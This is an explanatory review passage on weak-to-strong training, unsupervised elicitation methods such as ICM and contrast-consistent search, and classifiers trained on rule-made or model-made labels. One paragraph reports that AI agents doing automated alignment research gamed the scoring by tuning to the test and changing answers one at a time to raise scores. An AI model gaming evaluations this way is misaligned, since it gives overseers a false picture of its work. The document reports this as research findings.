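The method that worked best on language tasks lets the student hold on to its own answers. Suppose the student gives "yes" a probability *f*, and the teacher gives it a probability *w*. Let *h* be 1 if *f* is above a threshold and 0 otherwise, so that *h* is the student's own answer with its doubts removed. The confidence loss is:

loss = (1 − α) × CE(f, w) + α × CE(f, h)

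Here CE is cross-entropy, a standard measure of how badly a prediction fits its target, and α sets how much weight the student's own answer gets. Minimizing this sum is the same as training the student towards a single target:

target = (1 − α)w + αh

For the largest students, α rose to 0.75. If such a student gives "yes" a probability of 0.9 and the teacher gives it 0.3, ordinary training pulls the student towards 0.3 and would eventually change its answer to "no". With the confidence loss, the target is 0.25 × 0.3 + 0.75 × 1, or 0.825, so the answer remains "yes". Even if the teacher were certain of "no", the target would be 0.75. At this weight, a single label from the teacher can make the student less sure of its answer but can't reverse it.

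The same arithmetic also reinforces the student's mistakes. If the student gives a wrong "yes" a probability of 0.6, the target is still 0.825, so training makes it more confident even though the teacher disagrees. Two details of the method limit this effect. The weight α starts at zero and rises over the first fifth of training, so the student learns the task from the teacher's labels before its own answers affect the target. The threshold also moves so that exactly half of the questions in each batch count as "yes". This prevents the student from giving every question the same answer, but it requires knowing how common each answer should be, and it is practical only when there are few possible answers.

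With the smallest teacher and the largest student, the confidence loss raised the median performance gap recovered (PGR) on language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. Agreement with the teacher fell, mainly on questions the teacher had got wrong. For small students the method was slightly worse than ordinary training, presumably because their own answers were less reliable. When Burns and colleagues put the teacher's answer into every question, the average PGR was only 4.6% even with the confidence loss.

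*Weak to strong*, a replication with public models by the non-profit research group EleutherAI, found a much smaller effect. A Qwen1.5 model with half a billion parameters taught a Llama 3 model with 8 billion. The student beat its teacher on all 21 datasets where there was room to improve. The confidence loss beat ordinary training on 16 of the 21, but the average improvement was small enough that chance could explain it (p = 0.135). EleutherAI notes that OpenAI also found little benefit for models of roughly these sizes.

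The replication team tried several other remedies, including having the student relabel its own training data and start again, and dropping the 10% of labels that fitted worst with the student's internal activations. None consistently helped. The team compared students only with the teacher and the ceiling, so the replication confirms that students can outperform weak teachers but doesn't show whether they outperformed a well-prompted model.

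### Anthropic's testbed and its five baselines

In April 2026, Wen and colleagues at Anthropic released a testbed that scores methods with and without a teacher on the same scale. The teacher is Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat, with half a billion parameters, and the student is Qwen3-4B-Base, with 4 billion. The three tasks are choosing the better of two chatbot replies, judging whether a solution to a mathematics problem is correct, and judging whether a program is correct. The test questions for each task include some that come from other datasets or are harder than the training questions.

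Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers:

- training on all of the teacher's labels
- training only on the labels the teacher was confident about
- unsupervised elicitation, which uses no outside labels
- critic training, in which the student learns by reinforcement to write critiques that help the teacher judge

The fifth baseline was the untrained student with a heavily optimised zero-shot prompt. All five baselines have a PGR, so readers can directly compare training on the teacher's labels with the two baselines that don't use the teacher, the prompt and unsupervised elicitation.

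Most of the five baselines had a PGR of about 0.2, and the best of the tuned methods reached 0.23 on chat preferences. A student that could recover a quarter of the gap from a prompt alone would therefore do better without any of the four tuned methods. Whether an untrained student can do this depends on the task. Wen and colleagues found that its zero-shot predictions were much weaker on code than on mathematics.

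They then gave the chat task to nine copies of the AI model Claude Opus 4.6, which proposed methods, ran experiments and shared their findings. After five days and a combined 800 hours of work, the best method had a PGR of 0.97. This figure probably overstates the method's performance on new questions, because the agents could check test scores as often as they liked and tune their methods to the test. In some submissions, the agents also exploited the scoring, for example by changing one answer at a time to see which version scored higher. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the researchers detected and disqualified these submissions.

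Performance on other tasks is better evidence. The researchers applied the best method to mathematics and code, allowing changes only to its settings. It reached a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code, the latter still about double the best hand-tuned result. A second method reached 0.75 on mathematics but, in Anthropic's words, "made matters worse" on code. Wen and colleagues attribute this failure to the method's heavy reliance on the student's zero-shot predictions, so the student's own errors, rather than the teacher's, seem to have caused it.

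Another of the agents' methods, with a PGR of 0.93, makes little use of the teacher at first. It looks for a direction in the student's internal activations that consistently separates the two replies, whichever comes first. This direction doesn't indicate which side means "better", so the method picks the side that agrees with most of the teacher's labels. That choice can be correct despite many mistakes by the teacher, as long as most of its labels are right. The method then trains the student mostly on labels that agree with this direction, and adjusts it to give confident answers that don't depend on the order of the replies.

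### Estimating when the teacher is wrong

The confidence loss gives the student's answers the same weight on every question. One of the agents' methods instead estimates how reliable the teacher is on each kind of question and relies on the student's judgement where the teacher is unreliable. Wen and colleagues report a PGR of 0.78 for this method on chat preferences.

The method first has the untrained student compare each pair of replies, A and B, using several prompts and both orders. Three prompts and two orders, for example, produce six measurements of how strongly the student prefers A. Their average gives the student's prior, which is its probability that A is better before the teacher's label is taken into account. The spread of the measurements shows how stable that preference is.

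Next, the method estimates how often the teacher is wrong. It assumes that the error rate depends on the teacher's confidence, the student's average preference, how stable that preference is, and whether the two models agree. Because the better reply is unknown, the method allows for both possibilities and chooses the error rates that make the teacher's actual labels most probable.

Bayes' rule then combines the prior with the teacher's label. Suppose the student gives A a probability of 0.8 and the teacher prefers B. The probability that A is better, after taking the teacher's label into account, depends on how often the teacher is right about comparisons of this kind:

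| How often the teacher is right | Probability that A is better |
|---|---|
| 90% | 0.31 |
| 60% | 0.73 |
| 50% | 0.80 |

If a student has a prior of 0.8 on its answer, a teacher that disagrees has to be right more than 80% of the time to change it. A teacher that is right 90% of the time therefore changes the answer. One that is right half the time provides no information, so the student's prior stands.

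The method makes these probabilities more extreme where the evidence is strong and less extreme where it is weak, then trains the student on them. The student should be more accurate after training, so the method uses its predictions to re-estimate the teacher's error rates and calculate new labels. It runs this cycle twice. Alternating between estimating unknown labels and refitting a model to them is a standard statistical technique called expectation-maximization.

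The method has no correct labels, so it can detect the teacher's errors only from the teacher's confidence and the student's own predictions. If the student makes stable, confident errors, the method can treat a correct teacher as unreliable and discard good labels. If the student's predictions hardly favour one label over another, the method has little to correct the teacher with.

Wen and colleagues tried the method on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system and data on which chat replies are more helpful. The best version improved the held-out score by 0.5 points, which was within the noise. The problem seems to have been that the base model's preferences between replies were too weak to correct many labels. The researchers had asked the model only for a single letter, A or B, and suspect that letting it reason first would have brought out more of its knowledge.

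The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* describes this as the failure of the winning method, and Anthropic's summary also calls the method tested the agents' most effective one. But the detailed account by Wen and colleagues identifies it as the method that had scored 0.78. The trial therefore provides little evidence about whether the method that scored 0.97 would work on a larger model.

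Lang and colleagues' simpler method, which lets the student label the questions it can probably answer, also beat the confidence loss. Its PGR was about 4 to 26 percentage points higher with both teachers and on all three question-answering tasks they tried.

### Similarity between teacher and student

All of these methods depend on the teacher and student having learned different things. If both get the same questions wrong, neither can correct the other. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, tested whether measuring this overlap before training can predict how much the student will gain.

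Counting how often two models agree isn't enough, because accurate models agree often just by being right. Suppose two models each answer 80% of a set of yes-or-no questions correctly, and their mistakes are unrelated. They will agree on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 68%, of the questions. Goel and colleagues therefore measure how far agreement goes beyond this level:

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

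If the two models actually agree on 84% of the questions, their similarity is (0.84 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or 0.5. A value of 0 means their mistakes overlap no more than chance would predict. The full measure uses the probabilities each model gives to the possible answers, so a near-tie counts differently from a confident choice.

The researchers trained 12 pairs of models on 15 of OpenAI's language tasks, using the confidence loss. The more alike the teacher and the untrained student were, the less the student gained, with a correlation of −0.85. Much of this relationship reflected accuracy, since a teacher that is much more or less accurate than its student also tends to differ from it more. Controlling for the accuracy gap weakened the correlation to −0.35. Similarity then explains about 12% of the variation in gains that the accuracy gap leaves unexplained, so it has some predictive value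 but is too weak to choose a teacher by on its own.

The study also gives the untrained student's score, which is rare in this literature. Averaged over all 180 training runs, the accuracies were:

| Model | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Untrained student | 75.1% |
| Teacher | 79.2% |
| Student trained on the teacher's labels | 82.5% |
| Student trained on correct labels | 86.3% |

The average student thus gained 7.4 points from its teacher, although students may have lost accuracy in individual runs. These teachers were about four points more accurate than the untrained students because they had trained on correct labels for the task. The result is therefore good evidence that a small specialist can help a larger generalist, but much weaker evidence about a teacher that is less accurate than its prompted student.

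With a teacher of that kind, differing from the student could be a disadvantage. When two models disagree on a yes-or-no question, one of them is right, and it is more often the one with the higher overall accuracy. So if a less accurate teacher often disagrees with its student, most of its corrections are wrong. The student could still gain from the correct ones, but only if its training could distinguish them from the wrong ones.

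To see what students learned from their teachers, Goel and colleagues looked at questions where the teacher and a student trained on correct labels gave different answers. Where the teacher was wrong, a student trained on the teacher's labels was still right 71.9% of the time, so it must have relied on its own knowledge. Where only the teacher was right, that student was right 42.2% of the time. The researchers attribute this to knowledge passed on by the teacher, though some of these answers would have been right by chance. A student that correctly answered every question that either the teacher or the student trained on correct labels got right would score about 89%, almost three points above the usual ceiling.

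The researchers do not claim that similarity itself causes smaller gains. To test this, they would have to make a model less like its teacher without making it less capable, and nobody has a good way to do that. They also compared 130 public models and found that more capable ones tend to make mistakes that are more alike. If similarity does reduce gains and this trend continues, future students will gain less from other models' labels.

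The measure is of limited use as a check before training because calculating it requires correct answers. Observed agreement can be calculated without them, but expected agreement depends on how accurate each model is. This is consistent with Li and Cai's proof that unlabelled data alone may not show which teacher is better. The measure can help a developer avoid training on an unpromising teacher's labels, but a developer with enough correct answers to calculate it can also use them to test for harm directly, by scoring the student before and after training.

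## Human labels compared with no labels: unsupervised elicitation of language models

One direct way to test whether a teacher does harm is to train two copies of the same model, one on the teacher's labels and one on labels the model produces itself. Wen and colleagues made this comparison in their 2025 paper *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, with people as the teachers. On several tasks, the copy trained on human labels performed worse than the copy trained on the model's own labels.

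### How the method chooses its labels

The method, internal coherence maximization (ICM), takes a list of claims and searches for the set of true-or-false labels with the highest score:

score = α × P − I

P is the mutual predictability of the labels. To calculate it, the researchers hide one label at a time, put all the other claims and their labels in the model's prompt as worked examples, and take the log of the probability the model assigns to the hidden label. P is the sum of these logs. I is the number of contradictions among the labels. α is the weight on predictability, and was between 20 and 50 in the experiments.

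The paper illustrates the score with four claims:

1. Lying is more harmless than honesty.
2. Honesty is more harmless than lying.
3. Hacking unit tests (automatic checks on a program) is more harmless than writing correct code.
4. Writing correct code is more harmless than hacking unit tests.

Claims 1 and 2 need opposite labels, and so do claims 3 and 4. Marking 2 and 4 true and the others false gives four labels that all follow from one idea of harmlessness, so each is easy to predict from the rest. With invented probabilities and α = 50, the scores might look like this:

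| Labels for claims 1 to 4 | Probability of each label, given the others | Contradictions | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| False, true, false, true | 0.90 | 0 | −21 |
| True, false, true, false | 0.60 | 0 | −102 |
| False, true, true, false | 0.20 | 0 | −322 |
| All true | 0.95 | 2 | −12 |

The worst answer gets the best score here, because a prompt full of "true" makes another "true" easy to predict. This happens in practice too. When Wen and colleagues left out the consistency rules on a set of chatbot replies, the search almost always ended with the same label on everything. ICM therefore repairs contradictions as it finds them, instead of relying on the penalty in the score:

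1. Give a few items random labels.
2. Pick another item and have the model label it, using the items labelled so far as examples.
3. If the new label contradicts an old one, try every consistent pair of labels for the two items and keep the best-scoring pair.
4. Accept the change if it raises the score. If it lowers the score, accept it only sometimes, and less often as the search goes on.
5. Repeat from step 2 until every item has a label, which takes two to four attempts per item on average, then fine-tune the model on the result.

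The search can revise early labels, which limits the harm from initial mistakes. Even when all the initial labels were wrong, accuracy on a test of common misconceptions fell only moderately.

### Results against human and correct labels

The main experiments used Llama 3.1 models on three tasks: checking solutions to word problems (GSM8K), judging claims about common misconceptions (TruthfulQA), and choosing the more helpful and harmless of two chatbot replies (Alpaca). The researchers also tried GPT-4o, a commercial model, as a teacher. Accuracies, in per cent, were:

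| Source of the training labels | GSM8K | TruthfulQA | Alpaca |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 48 | 60 | 50 |
| Correct labels | 78.1 | 92.0 | – |
| Human annotators | – | – | 65.5 |
| GPT-4o | 75.1 | 81.9 | 65.2 |
| The model itself (ICM) | 77.0 | 90.9 | 68.0 |

The Alpaca column contains the test of imperfect human teachers. Each training item had a label from one person, while the test answers came from a majority vote of four. Training on the human labels raised accuracy by about 15 points over the untrained model, but training the same model without them raised it 2.5 points more.

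People did much worse on another task, deciding which of two blog posts a man had written. Five annotators were right on about 60% of the test pairs, and on only 53.8% of the 48 pairs they labelled as examples for the model. ICM reached about 80% accuracy, the same as with correct labels, while prompting with the human labels gave much lower accuracy.

Wen and colleagues tested whether these models tolerate wrong labels well enough that any labels of similar accuracy would do. They corrupted correct labels at random until they were only as accurate as ICM's, and prompts containing the corrupted labels gave substantially worse results. A prompt holds few examples, so random errors have little chance to average out. ICM's errors also match what the model would already predict, so they may hurt its performance less.

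Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei applied ICM to moral judgments in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*. On Norm Bank, a collection of everyday moral questions, three of four models did slightly better when trained on ICM's labels than on human labels. On most tasks in ETHICS, another collection, the two kinds of labels worked equally well. The comparison is not exact because, according to the paper, the human-label runs started from chat models and the ICM runs started from models that had only been pretrained.

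### When human labels do better

Wen and colleagues also trained reward models for chatbots, this time comparing ICM with the higher-quality human labels that Anthropic uses in production. Long conversations don't fit into one prompt, so the researchers used a version of ICM that splits the data into parts, fine-tunes a model on all but one part, and uses that model to relabel the remaining part.

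On RewardBench, a public test of reward models, training on 5,000 unlabelled comparisons beat training on 512 human-labelled ones by 15.2% with Claude 3.5 Haiku as the student and by 6% with the more capable Claude 4 Sonnet. Some of this lead came from having ten times as much data. When ICM had only 512 unlabelled comparisons, its average score fell from 0.69 to 0.63 for Haiku and from 0.79 to 0.74 for Sonnet. By these figures, with 512 comparisons each, ICM would still beat human labels for Haiku but would be about level with them for Sonnet. Comparing unequal amounts of data is still fair for a developer who can collect unlabelled conversations cheaply and can't afford many human labels.

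Against 5,000 human labels, ICM kept a slight lead for Haiku but fell behind on average for Sonnet. Two difficult parts of the test, one on chat and one on mathematics, help explain the Sonnet result. Most of the reward models scored close to chance on them, while Sonnet trained on 5,000 human labels reached 0.66.

The number of human labels affects how they compare with ICM's. A few hundred may contain too many mistakes and too little information to improve on what the model already knows. With thousands, random mistakes matter less, and careful annotators can teach distinctions the model had not learned. ICM can produce any number of labels, but all of them come from the model's existing knowledge. The student must also be able to learn what the extra human labels teach, which may be why they helped Sonnet more than Haiku.

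Wen and colleagues found the same division in chatbots. They trained two assistants based on Claude 4 Sonnet, one using a reward model trained on ICM's labels and the other using a reward model trained on human labels. The two performed equally well on average, but the one trained with ICM's labels did better on chat and safety and worse on mathematics and coding.

### Simpler methods and larger datasets

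In January 2026, Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues tested which parts of ICM produce its gains. They began with two randomly labelled examples in the prompt, which alone closed 53% to 93% of the gap between a prompt with no examples and one with many correctly labelled examples. The random labels carry no information about the right answers, but the examples show the model what kind of question to expect and how to answer it. Any teacher's labels would provide this benefit, however bad they were, so a prompt with no examples is too low a baseline.

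Their best simple method has the model label some items, then use those labels as examples for labelling others, and repeat. Between rounds, it removes contradictions by keeping the answer in which the model is most confident. On about 2,000 training items, fine-tuning with this method closed 91% to 99% of the gap between the untrained model and one trained on correct labels. It was also much faster than ICM. ICM took hours to label 256 items with a 70-billion-parameter model on four high-end processors, while the simple method labelled 1,000 in about 40 minutes.

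Wen and colleagues had credited most of ICM's success to mutual predictability, which the simple method never calculates. The simple method's results show that a developer can get most of the benefit without the elaborate search. Mutual predictability may still matter, because choosing each label in light of earlier ones tends to increase it anyway.

When Shrivastava and colleagues increased the training set to about 30,000 items, models trained on correct labels gained about 10 points. Most unsupervised runs gained less or nothing, and some collapsed to 50% to 55% accuracy within one or two passes through the data. Labelling everything once, before training, prevented the collapse, but the extra data still produced no gain. Shrivastava and colleagues did not run ICM at this size. Unsupervised elicitation also closed little of the gap on chat preferences in the testbed that Wen and colleagues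 released in 2026.

The follow-up also found problems with the original experiments. The prompts ended in a stray space, which makes Llama models predict a number instead of a word and may have lowered their scores. On the blog task, Shrivastava and colleagues measured about 75% for the untrained model, compared with about 65% in the original experiments, and about 78% with correct labels. They were unsure why the results differed. If their figures are right, the untrained model already scored almost as well as it did with correct labels, so annotators who were right 54% of the time could teach it almost nothing.

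The TruthfulQA result has a more serious flaw, because its consistency rule used the correct answers. One question asks for the largest European city that doesn't host its national government. The answers London, Rome and Moscow are all wrong, so the rule required them to share a label. A model that labelled one false would automatically label the others correctly. ICM's nine-point lead over GPT-4o's labels on this task is therefore weak evidence that a model does better without a teacher.

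Shrivastava and colleagues could not reproduce ICM's results with its published code either. On the Alpaca data, label accuracy rose to about 75% and then fell to about 46%.

### Coherent labels can be wrong

A model that trains on its own labels still depends on the supervision it received during pretraining. In *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026) define the coherence of a set of answers as the log of their joint probability under the model, a quantity closely related to ICM's mutual predictability. They prove that guiding learning by coherence gives the best guaranteed minimum accuracy when the model's probabilities match as closely as possible the process that produced the correct answers. The guarantee concerns the worst case, so it doesn't show that coherence beats other methods in practice.

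One of their examples shows how coherence can differ from accuracy. Suppose 30% of people put mayonnaise on both burgers and fries. Of the rest, half use mustard on burgers and, independently, half use ketchup on fries. Mayonnaise on both is the most coherent pair of answers, with a probability of 30%, against 17.5% for mustard and ketchup. But it would get fewer questions right on average, because each mayonnaise answer is right only 30% of the time, while mustard on burgers and ketchup on fries are each right 35% of the time.

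Pursuing coherence for too long can also undo some of its gains. Qiu and colleagues had a small Llama model repeatedly answer sets of 100 word problems, using its other answers as examples. Over 100 runs, average accuracy rose from about 25% to about 36% after 40 rounds. The best round in each run averaged about 46%, but identifying that round would have required the correct answers.

An earlier method shows more clearly why consistency doesn't guarantee truth. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022) introduced contrast-consistent search (CCS), which looks for answers in a model's internal activations. It turns each question into two texts, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". A simple classifier, called a probe, then gives the texts probabilities of being true, p₁ and p₂. CCS trains the probe to minimize:

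(p₁ − (1 − p₂))² + min(p₁, p₂)²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to one. The second discourages the probe from giving both texts a probability of 0.5. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 produce a loss of 0.01, while 0.5 and 0.5 produce 0.25.

*Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) proves that a probe can achieve a perfect loss by tracking any yes-or-no property of the questions. For example, a probe could give "Yes" a probability of 1 and "No" a probability of 0 whenever the question contains the letter q, and do the reverse otherwise. Its loss would be zero, even though its output would not depend on which answer is correct. The proof does not show that training will find such probes.

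Their experiments show that CCS probes can learn the wrong feature. They randomly added "Banana" or "Shed" to the end of prompts about film reviews. The probes' accuracy at judging whether a review was positive fell to 50%, and many of them identified the added word perfectly instead. When the prompt included the opinion of a character called Alice, the probes predicted her opinion instead of the review's. Other unsupervised methods made the same mistakes, because they found whichever feature was most prominent in the model's activations.

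ICM did better than CCS on all three of its main benchmarks, by 10 points on word problems and by more on the other two. Wen and colleagues argue that mutual predictability helps avoid irrelevant features. But on those benchmarks, the correct answer may have been the most prominent feature.

### Misleading features, unbalanced data and unanswerable questions

Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, built datasets without that advantage. They tested CCS, a similar probe based on principal component analysis (PCA), and the method of labelling items in rounds. They also tested easy-to-hard training, which trains a probe on correct labels for an easy task, in this case judging which of two numbers is larger, in the hope that the skill carries over to a harder one. They did not test ICM or any other method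 that fine-tunes the model, so the results may not fully apply to those methods.

The tests of misleading features used a Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion parameters, which had to choose between a right and a wrong solution to a word problem. When the prompt included a statement that a professor agreed with one of the solutions, chosen at random, most methods lost more than 10 points of accuracy. Extra punctuation in one solution usually lowered accuracy by less than 5 points, and a change of tense usually by less than 2, presumably because these features are less prominent to the model than an expert's opinion.

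Naturally occurring features did more damage. When the task was to judge whether statements by politicians and other public figures were factually correct, nearly every method produced labels that matched the statements' political leaning better than their accuracy. When the task was to judge whether online comments were sexually explicit, nearly every method's labels matched toxicity at least as well as explicitness. This happened even though the prompts clearly stated what to look for.

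Unbalanced data is a problem for tasks such as detecting attacks, where nearly all the examples are harmless. Canavan and colleagues tested methods on sequences of computer commands, some of which downloaded and ran malicious software. They scored each method by how often it ranked a malicious sequence as more suspicious than a safe one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. When 99% or all of the training examples were safe, no method that learned from them scored above 0.75. Results were poor even with balanced data, which the researchers attribute partly to irrelevant features such as answer length.

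The failure of CCS and PCA has a plausible cause. Before training the probe, both methods subtract the average activations for texts ending in "Yes" and for texts ending in "No", so that the probe can't just detect the last word. But if every claim in the training data is correct, "Yes" always makes a true statement and "No" a false one, so subtracting the averages also removes part of the difference between true and false. On word problems, both probes did get much worse when all the training solutions were correct. This can't be the whole explanation, though, because the same argument applies when all the solutions are incorrect, and the probes did not get worse in that case.

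The remaining tests mixed solutions to word problems with political opinions that have no correct answer. A good method should give confident scores to the solutions and middling scores to the opinions. Canavan and colleagues measured how much of the variation in scores came from differences among the solutions. A method that gave all the opinions similar, middling scores would reach nearly 100%, and one that treated opinions just like solutions would reach 50%. Every unsupervised and easy-to-hard method stayed below 60%, including some that ranked the solutions well.

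The research summary *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) identifies two causes. Some probes had learned to separate mathematics from politics instead of true from false. The method that labels answers in rounds ended up marking all the politically liberal ones as correct. A probe trained with labels performed well, but those labels included the information that the opinions had no right answer. A human teacher can supply that information, and the unsupervised methods failed to find it.

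### How much easy labels and ensembles help

Easy-to-hard training gave the best result on the unbalanced commands. With a 70-billion-parameter model, the probe trained only to compare numbers reached 0.87. The commands' imbalance could not affect this probe because it never saw them during training. With the 8-billion-parameter model, it reached only 0.67, below the 0.75 that CCS could reach on balanced data. Labels for an easy task can therefore replace labels for the real task in some cases, but only if the model represents truth similarly in both tasks.

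Canavan and colleagues tried combining the two approaches by training one probe on the CCS loss for the hard task and correct labels for the easy one. They intended the unlabelled data to show which features matter in the hard task, and the easy labels to rule out those unrelated to truth. They also built ensembles, which add up the scores of 128 or 256 probes in case the most prominent feature is the wrong one but others are right. One version gave more weight to the probes that did best on the easy task. Another used no labels and reversed any probe whose predictions differed from the rest on more than half of the examples.

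These remedies helped on some tests, but no method did well on all of them. Ensembles of PCA probes were the only methods whose labels followed factual accuracy more closely than political leaning, but they did not prevent the confusion between toxicity and explicitness.

Canavan and colleagues could detect these failures because they had the correct answers. A developer training without a teacher may not have them, and a high coherence score wouldn't reveal the problem, since labels based on political leaning can be as consistent as labels based on the facts. Even a small set of trusted labels could help the developer detect it.

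People also have to specify what the labels mean. Wen and colleagues built a task in which the better of two poems was always the one that mentioned the sun. ICM did no better than chance, because nothing the model had learned about good poems favored mentioning the sun. In *Unsupervised Elicitation*, a summary of their work, Wen, Ankner and colleagues accept that the method still needs human input, such as a description of the task. Human labels held the model back on the particular benchmarks where ICM beat them, but dropping the teacher may still be unsafe on a task where nobody can check what the model has learned instead.

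## Text classifiers trained on rule-made labels: how many trusted examples reveal the harm

A small set of trusted labels can show whether a teacher has harmed its student, but the number needed depends on the size of the harm. Some of the best evidence comes from comparing text classifiers taught by hand-written rules with copies trained directly on a few correct labels.

### How rules label text

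*Structured Exploration and Exploitation of Label Functions for Automated Data Annotation* (2026) defines a labelling function as a rule that either labels a text or abstains. *Weaker Than You Think* (Zhu, Shen and colleagues, 2023) gives examples for film reviews. One rule marks a review as positive if it contains "beautiful", "handsome" or "talented", and another marks it as negative if it contains "than this" or "than the film". The dataset has five such rules. On average, each labels about 24% of the reviews and is right about 70% of the time.

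The next step combines the rules' votes. If three rules are each right 70% of the time and their mistakes are unrelated, a majority vote is right 78% of the time. If all three depend on the same misleading word, voting doesn't improve accuracy. Some methods therefore estimate how reliable each rule is and produce a probability for each label. According to *Reliable Programmatic Weak Supervision with Confidence Intervals for Label Probabilities* (2025), some of these methods assume that the rules' guesses are independent given the true label, while others allow for dependence. For the film reviews, a simple majority vote was right 74% of the time.

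Finally, a classifier trains on the combined labels. It can handle texts that no rule covers and is often more accurate than the rules. But rules make systematic errors. In *Stronger Than You Think* (2025), Zhang, Cai and colleagues note that a rule looking for "not" in chemistry papers could also match "notable".

### Training on the trusted examples instead

By 2023, researchers had reported impressive results from several methods for training on rule-made labels. They had also used correctly labelled validation examples, often thousands, to choose settings and decide when to stop training. Zhu and colleagues tested how well a student would do if trained directly on those examples.

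The experiments used RoBERTa-base, a fairly small pretrained language model, on eight English datasets, with tasks that included sorting news by topic, judging reviews, classifying questions and finding names in text. One of the five methods tested was ordinary fine-tuning on the rules' labels. The other four gave suspect labels less weight, corrected them, or had the student retrain on its own predictions.

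Two of the methods can't run without correct validation labels. Without those labels, the other three did about as well as the rules or worse. Choosing settings by agreement with the rules' labels worked no better than choosing them at random.

With fewer than five correctly labeled examples per class, a student trained on the rules' labels by one of the best methods did better than a student trained on the correct labels. From about ten per class, the student trained on correct labels usually did better. The comparison was harder for the task of finding names, because one sentence can contain several names, but training on correct labels did better with 50 sentences on one dataset and 400 on the other.

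Zhang and colleagues later tabulated the 2023 results for ordinary fine-tuning. The table below gives accuracy in per cent on five of the tasks. The students in the "rules" columns used the correct examples only for validation.

| Task | 5 per class: correct only | 5 per class: rules | 50 per class: correct only | 50 per class: rules | 50 per class: rules, then correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
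| News topics | 77.0 | 84.0 | 88.0 | 87.2 | 88.2 |
| Business reviews | 74.0 | 76.0 | 95.0 | 82.0 | 91.0 |
| Film reviews | 70.5 | 79.5 | 88.0 | 81.8 | 86.4 |
| Question types | 63.0 | 64.0 | 93.0 | 68.0 | 94.0 |
| Chemical relations | 42.0 | 51.0 | 72.0 | 55.0 | 73.0 |

The rules' labels helped on every task when there were five trusted examples per class, but with 50 per class, relying on them lowered scores by 1 to 25 points. The loss is only relative to training directly on the trusted examples, since RoBERTa can't do these tasks before it is trained on them.

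Most of the loss disappeared when the student trained on the rules' labels first and the correct examples afterwards. On business reviews, this student still scored four points below one trained only on correct examples, but the gap was 0.4 points when Zhang and colleagues repeated the experiment. On film reviews, a loss of 1.6 points became a gain of 2.1. These results are weak evidence that rule-made labels do damage that training on correct ones can't repair.

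The choice of correctly labeled examples matters too. Zhu and colleagues found that the second stage worked best when about half of the examples contradicted the rules' labels, and much worse when more than 70% agreed with them. An example that agrees with the rules can reinforce the shortcut the student has already learned.

### Tasks with many classes

Zhang and colleagues argued that the older benchmarks were too easy, with few classes and often crude rules. They assembled harder tasks and measured the crossover point, the number of correct labels at which training on those labels alone overtakes training first on the rules' labels. The crossover came at fewer than 200 labels on four of six older tasks, but at more than 1,000 on two of the new ones, which involved sorting bank customers' questions into 77 types and product reviews into 31 categories.

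With 250 correct labels, the student that classified bank questions scored 75.2% if it had first trained on the rules' labels and 57.1% if it had not. With 1,000 correct labels, the scores were 86.5% and 84.9%. On product reviews, training first on the rules' labels added only 2.5 points with about 360 correct labels and almost nothing with 5,800.

The bank result conflicts with the 2023 findings less than you would expect from the two papers' titles. A thousand labels spread over 77 classes is only about 13 per class, close to the ten at which Zhu and colleagues found that direct training usually did better. Zhang and colleagues also trained the student on the correct labels after the rule-made ones, which made the rules more likely to help.

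On a third task, finding unfair clauses in terms of service, there was no crossover within the 200 correct labels available. Both students were about 91% accurate, but a student could reach 90% by always choosing the most common class, which contains more than nine in ten clauses. The rules raised the F1 score, averaged equally over the classes, from 0.35 to 0.58. F1 falls when a classifier misses examples or raises false alarms. Accuracy showed almost none of this benefit, and it could also fail to show harm to a rare class.

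Better rules raised the crossover. For chemical relations, the researchers revised the rules after consulting a domain expert. The rules' accuracy on the texts they labelled rose from 55% to 63%, and the crossover rose from about 600 correct labels to more than 800. Rules written by GPT-4o covered more texts but were usually less accurate. On the unfair clauses, GPT-4o's rules were right 15% of the time, compared with 91% for rules written by a law graduate.

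### When a vision-language model supplies the labels

The crossover also appears when the teacher is a model. In *From Theory to Decision Rule* (2026), Xu, James and Ryu used BiomedCLIP, a model trained on medical images and their captions, to label images for smaller classifiers. They mixed these weak labels with varying numbers of expert labels. They then measured each classifier's area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that it ranks a random positive image above a random negative one (0.5 is chance).

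| Images | Expert labels at the crossover | AUC, expert labels only | AUC, weak labels added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lymph-node tissue | about 100 | 0.970 (5,000 labels) | 0.874 (50,000 added) |
| Skin lesions | 20–50 | 0.812 (500 labels) | 0.672 (5,000 added) |
| Chest X-rays | 250–500 | 0.746 (5,000 labels) | 0.671 (5,000 added) |

Below the crossover, weak labels could help a great deal. With ten expert labels on lymph-node tissue, they raised the AUC from 0.579 to 0.846. Beyond the crossover, adding more weak labels did more harm, though 1,000 of them lowered the AUC of the student with 5,000 expert labels by only 0.016. Training on the weak labels first, as in the text experiments, might have avoided much of the loss. The questions for BiomedCLIP were also crude. For skin lesions, it only had to distinguish malignant from benign, while the student was learning eight diagnoses.

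The pattern of errors mattered as much as their number. On lymph-node tissue, BiomedCLIP was wrong 27.2% of the time, and students trained on its labels scored about 0.85. Students trained on correct labels flipped at random at the same rate scored about 0.95. On chest X-rays, students trained on randomly flipped labels did slightly worse than those trained on BiomedCLIP's. If ten X-rays in a thousand show some rare finding, flipping 28% of the labels leaves about seven of the ten correctly marked and adds about 280 false alarms. BiomedCLIP's labels are more useful because they roughly track whether an X-ray looks abnormal.

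An average can hide the harm here too. On chest X-rays, adding weak labels to 50 expert labels raised the student's average AUC by up to 0.09 but made it worse at recognising patients with no finding, whose X-rays make up more than half of the images.

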